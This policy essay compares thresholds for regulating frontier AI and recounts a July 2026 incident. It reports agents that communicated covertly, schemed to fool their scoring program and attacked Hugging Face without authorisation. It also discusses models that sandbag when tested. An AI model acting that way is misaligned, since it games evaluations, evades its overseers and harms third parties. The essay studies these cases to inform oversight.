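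The disclosure does not show that the state laws have missed a dangerous model, because a model can advance the frontier in coding, for example, without making a catastrophe more likely. backslashN worries that the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the methods developed since are three times as efficient. A developer could then match it with 10²⁶ operations, exactly the states' threshold. Both inputs are guesses, but the threshold may leave little margin even for the strongest models.

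Kaplan also revealed that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov, for example, had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ and now thinks some of them used less than 10²⁶. Epoch AI's projections also depend on outside estimates, so the number of models above the line may grow more slowly than they suggest. And if close observers can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator cannot tell from public information who has crossed the line. It would need the records of the developer or the data centre. (Anthropic supports a federal line at 10²⁵, and the disclosure helps its case by making 10²⁶ look too high.)

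### Lowering the number

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, as Anthropic proposes. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that leading models use roughly 10²⁷, about 100 times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because it implies that most of Anthropic's 2026 models use less than ten times the proposed threshold and may even fall below it.

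Sacks has a better point about small companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he predicted a draft bill with the 10²⁵ line would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The lower line would also need replacing soon, because progress of sixfold a year would offset a tenfold cut in only 15 months.

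A legislature could lower the threshold every year to keep up with efficiency gains. A threshold of 10²⁶ in 2026, divided by six each year, would fall to about 4.6 × 10²³ by 2029. It would cover a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which costs less than $1 million to train. If efficiency gains hold at that scale, the model could be as capable as one trained at the 2026 threshold, and there would be little reason to exempt it. If the gains shrink at small scale, as Davidson's example suggests, the law would burden its developer without good reason. The regulator could not tell which was true from the compute figure alone.

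### Adding a test of revenue or spending

Anthropic's proposal would protect start-ups with a second test, which limits the rules to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A start-up that spent $14 million on one training run would be exempt. If the bill keeps this test, it answers most of Sacks's objection. A large company would be covered if any of its models crossed the compute threshold, so lawmakers could set that threshold low without affecting thousands of small firms.

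The weakness of company-size tests is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general tests of this kind for that reason, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They also warn that such tests can cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Requiring a large training run as well mostly solves this problem, but small companies with dangerous models would still be exempt. A developer that gives its weights away may earn very little from a model that millions of people use. Revenue figures also arrive late. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could release a powerful model months before the strictest duties applied to it.

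Research spending is a better test than revenue for companies with few customers, and better than the cost of a single run. New York's original $100 million minimum for a run would have weakened as computing became cheaper. The $140 million run of 10²⁶ operations would have met it, but a 30% fall in price would have exempted the same run. A company's total research spending is harder to shrink because it includes staff and failed experiments. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research, and companies near the line would have reason to classify some of it as something else.

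### Using compute to decide who needs assessment

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone" and may work best as an easy initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Crossing the compute threshold would trigger an assessment, and the results would determine whether stricter duties applied.

Using compute only to decide which models to assess makes a low threshold much more affordable. Suppose 50 models cross the threshold, five of them are dangerous enough to need strict safety duties, and those duties cost $10 million per model. Applying the duties to all 50 would cost $500 million. If an assessment costs $200,000 per model and identifies the right five, the total is $60 million. A safe model that crosses the threshold incurs only the cost of an assessment, so a regulator can set the threshold low enough to allow for better algorithms,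 which let developers build dangerous models with less compute. The heavier the duties, the more this approach saves. In November, California published plans for mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

The AI Act already works partly this way, since the developer of a model above the 10²⁵ threshold can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. But the rebuttal depends on a comparison with other models, and a model does not become less dangerous to the public when a better one comes out. A model that could help someone attack a power grid this year could do the same next year, when its developer might truthfully say that it had fallen behind the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation wants the legal definition to follow the frontier so that it covers only a few models. This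 would keep the burden on developers small, but dangerous models would no longer be covered once newer ones overtook them. A definition based on specific dangerous capabilities, which the Center also recommends, would avoid this if the capability threshold stayed fixed.

Regulators also need a way to identify risky models that fall below the compute threshold. The AI Act lets officials consider other evidence, including a model's test results, the size of its training data, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to a risky model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria, and the Commission can change the threshold. These powers could cover a distilled model that took very little compute to train, but someone would first have to notice what it could do, and by then the developer might already have published its weights.

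## Using capability tests as the trigger

A model trained with little compute can still be dangerous, and the most direct way to find out is to test what it can do. Several AI companies already use such tests to decide when their own safety measures must start. A government could write a similar trigger into law, but it would face two problems that the companies have already met. Test results are often unclear near the threshold, and somebody has to judge them.

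### How an if-then commitment works

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated precaution if a model shows a stated capability. To write one, a developer first identifies a way a model could cause a catastrophe, such as guiding a person with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. The developer then names the capability that would make this possible and chooses a test for it. For example, one group of novices might use the model to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus, while another group uses only the internet, and experts mark the plans. The threshold is the score, or the gap between the two groups' scores, at which the developer will treat the model as dangerous.

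The developer then commits to a safeguard for models that reach the threshold. For weapons capabilities, this might be a filter that blocks dangerous answers and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. The commitment also has to cover what happens if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready. Usually the developer promises to withhold the model or to stop training more capable ones.

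People who disagree about how near a danger is can still agree on such a promise. Someone who thinks no model will be able to help with a weapon for twenty years gives up little by accepting safeguards that apply only once one can. But a test can only be run once there is a model to test. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the developer starts when a model meets the threshold, that model has to wait a year. Developers therefore set early-warning thresholds below the dangerous level and repeat the tests during development.

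METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, promoted the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted versions of it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks of this kind. California's SB 53 now obliges large frontier developers to publish one, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

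Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting on their own. Anthropic left the definition of Level 4 for later. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. A second version, in October 2024, replaced these broad descriptions with specific capability thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and tied each to a required level of protection.

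In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the weapons threshold, though it had not established this. In one trial, people who used the model to help plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

This rule treats doubt as a reason for precaution, which makes sense when the precaution causes little disruption. The filters targeted a narrow set of questions about weapons, so applying them unnecessarily would have barely affected most customers. The rule would be much harder to defend if it required a halt to all training, because few developers could prove that a capable model was harmless.

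About a week before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. The trigger worked as promised, but the standard it activated had become easier to meet.

The third version, in February 2026, made larger changes. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Its reasons were that test results had been ambiguous near the thresholds, that governments had not acted, and that if one careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records further changes to the thresholds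 for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Some of these changes came from ordinary learning. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would be informative, and keeping a bad threshold would have protected no one. But Anthropic made the changes as its models approached the thresholds, when the old promises were becoming harder to keep, and it could do so without anyone outside the company agreeing. The argument about careless rivals was also available in 2023. If it is a good reason to drop the promise to stop, then a voluntary promise would never have held under competition, whatever the tests showed. A legal duty on all developers would address that argument, at least within one country.

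### The threshold for AI research

The most important threshold in late 2026 concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. It covers how quickly all of a company's models improve, whereas a weapons test evaluates a single model.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain how recursive self-improvement could make that rate keep increasing, even though each advance tends to be harder to find than the last. They describe the balance between these two effects with a number, *r*, for a world in which AI does all the research. Progress slows if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates from three subfields of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else got in the way. The data are thin, and shortages of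 computing power for experiments could well slow progress. Still, a developer would want some warning before AI research was fully automated.

In a March 2025 revision, Anthropic set the line at two years of average progress in one year, taking the average from 2018 to 2024. It put that average at about a 35-fold yearly increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so the line stood at roughly 35 × 35, or about 1,000-fold in a year. The version in force since July 2026 has two conditions, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises:

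1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI doing AI research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic chose the factor of two, and other companies have set different thresholds. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved its highest category, "critical", for cases such as AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer could pass Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's.

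It is also less obvious what safeguard should follow, because a company can put a filter on a model but not on a rate of progress. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers the most concrete list of safeguards, drawn up at a workshop of 20 experts. It defines two thresholds, and a company reaches the lower one when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how its models are trained and checked, and should be able to detect agents using computing power for unauthorised work.

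A model reaches the higher threshold if it could improve itself or other systems enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. It would have to do this within about a year, with only a handful of people helping and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. Before a model reaches this threshold, Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their governments promptly about any catastrophic risk that emerges, and to protect their software against both the best-equipped attackers and their own AI systems.

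Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" because most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare. If a company waited for the threshold before starting, most of its safeguards would be more than two years late. If progress doubles in speed, AI will advance as much during two years of preparation as it used to in four, so the early warning has to come at a much lower level of capability.

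### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's November assessment examined this kind of acceleration using Anthropic's internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers into the work between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

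The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When other developers' models were included, the estimate fell to 1.4.

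Both ranges include 2, so the benchmark scores cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The baselines also differ. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average over the earlier period, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. A slow stretch before late 2025 may have lowered that average. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was 20% above the average, then 1.9 times the average is only about 1.6 times the fastest rate.

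The second condition is no easier to check. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. But it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Still, the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and this evidence meets that requirement.

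METR drew on much more than the index to reach its overall judgement of "about twice". Anthropic redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers can see why the figure might be 1.4 or 1.9, but not what persuaded most of the METR team to settle near 2. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

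Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra estimated how much faster software must be improving if the pace of capability growth has doubled. Capabilities grow through training compute and better software. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and only software has sped up, software must now improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If software supplied two thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

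Discovering better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls, staff estimated that it makes them about twelve times as fast. The similarity between these figures is only limited support for Cotra's estimate, because METR treats the polls as very loose evidence and modest changes to Cotra's assumptions would change the result a lot.

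### What Anthropic did next

Shortly before METR published, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its stock market flotation that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that it had already done so. On 10 November Anthropic said in a second amendment, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expects to build, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

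Counting expected progress gives a company some lead time, because a doubling will have happened months before the company can measure it with confidence. But this makes the trigger depend on a forecast, and forecasts in this field have been poor. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts that are too low, like this one, make a company more likely to miss the trigger. A company could produce an equally low forecast, in good faith or to avoid its own safeguards, and nobody outside could show that it was wrong.

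At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next large training run and adopted a short waiting period before using new models for capabilities research, although Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The threshold had not specified either measure in advance. Under a strict if-then commitment, anyone could have looked up on 10 November what Anthropic had to do.

### How often a test will be wrong

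Even tests for a clearer capability, such as help with a weapon, make errors. Suppose that 1 model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would catch 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 safe ones. About half of the flagged models would therefore be safe, even though the test classifies about 95% of all models correctly.

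The errors change if some models recognise that they are being tested and *sandbag*, meaning that they deliberately do worse than they can. Suppose this cuts the detection rate to 60%.

| Out of 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous | Test catches 90% | Test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 45 | 30 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 5 | 20 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged | about 48 | about 48 |
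| Share of alarms that are false | 51% | 61% |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 0.6% | 2.2% |

Four times as many dangerous models now pass, while total alarms fall from about 93 to 78. A regulator who watched only the alarms might conclude that models were becoming safer.

Nobody knows how large this effect is in practice. Bengio and colleagues reported that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A model that recognises a test will not necessarily sandbag, but the possibility makes a pass weaker evidence that a dangerous skill is absent. A regulator should therefore give a pass less weight than a fail. A model that shows a dangerous skill in a test has it, whereas one that doesn't show it may lack the skill, may be hiding it, or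 may have had poor instructions and tools.

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 5 in 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags about 5% of the safe ones. It would catch four or five dangerous models and flag about 50 safe ones, so over 90% of its alarms would be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Requiring unnecessary filters on 50 safe models would be a nuisance, but banning them could deprive people of a lot of useful technology.

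A regulator can also make the test stricter. In the earlier case, where 1 in 20 models is dangerous, a stricter test might catch 98% of dangerous models but flag 15% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, that catches 4 more dangerous ones and holds up 95 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than about 24 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. Almost everyone would accept that trade for a filter against weapons advice, but many would not accept it for a test that merely predicts biased hiring decisions.

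Real regulators will not have these percentages. There are too few frontier models to count errors over a thousand of them, and nobody learns that a dangerous model has passed unless something goes wrong. Developers can roughly estimate the detection rate by training a model to hide a skill and seeing whether their tests find it, but the result holds only for the kind of hiding they thought to build in.

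### Whether several indicators do better than one

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and two tests each catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones, with unrelated errors. If a flag from either test is enough, they catch 99% of the dangerous models but also flag about 93 safe ones. If both tests must flag a model, only two or three safe models are flagged, but about 10 dangerous ones pass. It is usually better to accept a flag from either test, then examine the flagged models more closely before imposing anything expensive.

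Test recognition undermines this, because a model that can recognise tests may evade both. If the tests' errors were unrelated, two tests that each catch 60% of dangerous models would let only 8 of the 50 through. But if the same 20 models recognise and evade both, 20 get through, as many as with one test. The second indicator should therefore be something other than a test, such as records of what a model did in ordinary use inside the company.

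For research automation, several different indicators already exist. These are the figures for Anthropic, the first two as reported by Chan and colleagues:

| Indicator | Reported change | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI writes | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Coding may not have been the slowest part of the research |
| Share of research work AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | The company decides what counts as high-level supervision |
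| Staff estimates of their own speed | About 12 times faster in October 2026 | Informal poll, and people judge their own productivity poorly |
| Rate of improvement on benchmarks | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers well-specified tasks, and models are running out of questions they get wrong |

Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that a large increase in code need not mean an equally large increase in research, although others at METR disagree. For example, if coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, while the rest stayed the same, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast. The share of code written by AI is also of limited use for tracking further progress, because it is already close to 100% and can't rise much more.

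A regulator can learn more from the indicators together than from any one of them. If AI's share of the code rose but benchmark progress stayed flat, the obvious explanation would be a bottleneck elsewhere. All four have risen at Anthropic, so it is hard to dismiss the acceleration as a quirk of one measure. However, they do not show whether research is accelerating by a factor of 1.4 or 2, and none of them measures the quality of research judgement, where current models are weaker.

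Having more indicators also makes it easier for a company to choose the most flattering one. A rule can prevent this by fixing the indicators and the consequence in advance. For instance, a sharp rise in any one indicator might trigger a review by outside assessors with full access, who would decide whether stricter duties should apply. Training compute can be another indicator, for models that nobody has tested yet.

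### Who should set the line and judge it

Under the voluntary frameworks, the company sets the threshold, chooses the test, runs it and announces the result. Anthropic has been more open about this than it had to be, which makes the problem easier to see. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence wasn't false, but when a threshold is exactly 2, the difference between 1.97 and 2 decides whether a duty applies, and the company that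 would bear that duty chooses how to describe the result.

An earlier case shows the value of outside review. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. The report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached the same conclusion from other evidence, including its own tests. A regulator who accepted the company's report alone would have reached that conclusion on inadequate evidence.

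METR is not fully independent either, as it has acknowledged. It takes no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models and decided what METR could publish. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and an evaluator is in a weak position to tell a company that it has crossed a threshold if the company can deny it access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review done in October, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

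The law does little about this so far. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either fail to cover AI research inside companies adequately or do not specify which indicators to report. They propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors, and suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test systems before companies use them internally. (Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are among the co-authors, so the idea has some support inside the industry.)

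A legislature, or an agency answerable to one, should set the threshold for regulation, because doing so means deciding how much risk the public should bear. Whether a model or a company has reached that threshold is a technical question, which accredited evaluators could answer if they had a legal right to the data and didn't need the company's invitation. The company would supply the evidence and could contest the finding, but it should not make the final decision, because a delay of even a few months could cost it billions in sales.

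Giving the decision to officials instead of the company creates other risks, because they may know less than the developer and may use the power unfairly. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except the one it favours. Publishing the threshold and the reasons for each finding would make such favouritism easier to spot, but the most informative evidence about research automation is also what companies most want to keep secret. The public could not check the judgement without that evidence, so a court or legislative committee would need to review it in private.

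## Waiting for an incident

Legislatures rarely decide in advance what will trigger regulation. More often, they act after visible harm. American drug law developed this way. In 1938, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe, a year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The next major change came in 1962, after thalidomide was found to cause severe birth defects.

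### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and about 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The company withdrew it in November 1961. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe.

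Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959, and in April 1961 he introduced a bill to regulate it more strictly. Fifteen months later, opponents had weakened the bill in committee and it was stuck. On 15 July 1962, The Washington Post reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. The Senate passed a stronger version of the bill unanimously in August, and President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, 87 days after the article. Congress could move that fast because it had a bill and years of testimony ready, and because the FDA already existed to enforce the law.

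Only part of the law addressed the problems thalidomide had exposed. Companies now had to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug, whereas before they could start after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Researchers also had to get patients' consent before testing drugs on them. But the most demanding rule was that companies had to prove a drug worked. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative but was unsafe, and the old law had been enough for Kelsey to stop it.

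In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 drug law, then compared the prediction with the actual number. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it, and he blamed the law for the fall. He concluded that consumers lost about as much each year as they would have from a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

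Later work suggests that Peltzman blamed the law for too much. The number of new drugs had been falling since the late 1950s. In 1978 the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the United States would otherwise have matched Britain's decline, the law and any other factors specific to the United States account for a further halving. By 1984 a government review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 had also found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, whereas Peltzman had thought that few ineffective drugs were on sale. Patients lose little when such drugs disappear. Still, even a halving would be a serious loss, and the rule that probably did most to cause it would not have prevented thalidomide.

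### The attack on Hugging Face

AI had its own, far less harmful incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including a research model that it never meant to release. Agents in these tests attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had asked them to.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks they could not solve, so they worked together on ways to fool the program that would score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would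 help the group. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they were trying to evade.

The three investigators work at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and read transcripts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI could redact their report, but they found no important redactions beyond those they noted. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had handled earlier signs of trouble, so their report provides good evidence of what the agents did but little about why the company was slow to notice.

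OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the security team fixed some of the weaknesses involved, but its leaders did not know about the messages or grasp what they meant, and testing resumed. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 10 to 13 July. Hugging Face reported a breach on 16 July, an OpenAI alert flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

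The agents obtained limited private data, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. But OpenAI did not stop the attack while it was happening. According to Wijk and colleagues, activity dropped after 11 July because many of the agents' runs ended and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scoring.

### How long the responses took

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It had 1,134 signatures that day, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement is about automated AI research, however, and does not mention the attack.

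OpenAI's own response is also hard to attribute to a single cause. After the attack, it immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August it slowed work on a separate model, Astra, because early evidence suggested it might meet the "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had no part in the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It gave both the attack and Astra as reasons. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging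 Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The attack and the if-then commitment in its safety framework both gave OpenAI reasons for caution, and nobody outside the company can tell how much it would have done for either reason alone.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after slowing the model's development (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Later that month, the company disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models again, then held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). In both cases, OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when it had done enough to restart.

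The White House acted on 29 September. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
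2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

This is a sensible list, and the first item addresses what happened in July. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that ignored it would not be fined, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

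That same day, a bill that would have imposed legal duties failed in the Senate. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent and that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards and required developers to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. One objection is enough to stop a bill under unanimous consent, so the outcome does not show how many senators supported it.

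The table counts from 10 July, when the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after the attack began | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members introduce a bill on emergency shutdowns | 13 | Nobody, unless it passes |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | 18 | Nobody |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses its two-week training pause | 39 | OpenAI, by its own choice |
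| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again | about 75 | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 81 | Nobody in law |
| 29 September | Cruz blocks Warner's bill | 81 | Nobody |
| 18 November | Experts advise California to adopt a shutdown power | 131 | Nobody, unless the legislature acts |

Some of these might have happened without the attack. The published draft of the House bill, for instance, is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

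Congress passed the drug law 87 days after the newspaper story about Kelsey. In 2026, the 87th day after OpenAI's disclosure was 16 October, and federal AI legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November. The comparison is a little unfair to Congress, because thalidomide had thousands of victims, and photographs of them moved people who had never thought about drug approval, while the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Legislators in 1962 also had an existing agency to strengthen, whereas Warner's bill would have had to create its safety board first.

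### What an incident can settle

An incident can end an argument about whether a danger is real. Before July, a sceptic could dismiss an attack organised by AI agents themselves as science fiction. After it happened, OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that Warner's July bill would have made incident reporting voluntary, whereas his September bill made it compulsory. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, backed mandatory testing before release.

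Legislators can agree that a problem exists and still disagree on the remedy. Warner said no senator he had spoken to opposed acting. Cruz shared the concern, but thought the bill gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal rules to deal with conflicting state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. He is working on a separate bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), only this separate bill had a chance before 2027.

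Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" involving AI happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the session afterwards. This is an understandable way to manage a crowded calendar, but it makes the timing of the law depend on the next disaster.

That works only if the incident that persuades people comes early enough. Amodei argues that the July attack is easy to dismiss because it did so little damage, but that a more capable swarm, equally willing to ignore its instructions, could have been catastrophic. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one man's guess, but if he is right, the illustrative statute, with its 33-month lead time, would arrive 21 to 27 months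 too late, while a standing power that took four months would arrive before the danger. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, as a warning, the attack "might be the last one we get".

There may well be other minor incidents, but a government can fail to act on them. Suppose minor incidents are ten times as common as disasters, and each has a 30% chance of producing an adequate law. For every disaster there are then, on average, three minor incidents that would lead to a law, so a disaster comes first one time in four. If the chance of a law is only 10%, a disaster comes first half the time. Both estimates are optimistic, because they assume the law works as soon as it passes. Having a bill and an agency ready, as Congress did in 1962, makes each incident more likely to produce an adequate law.

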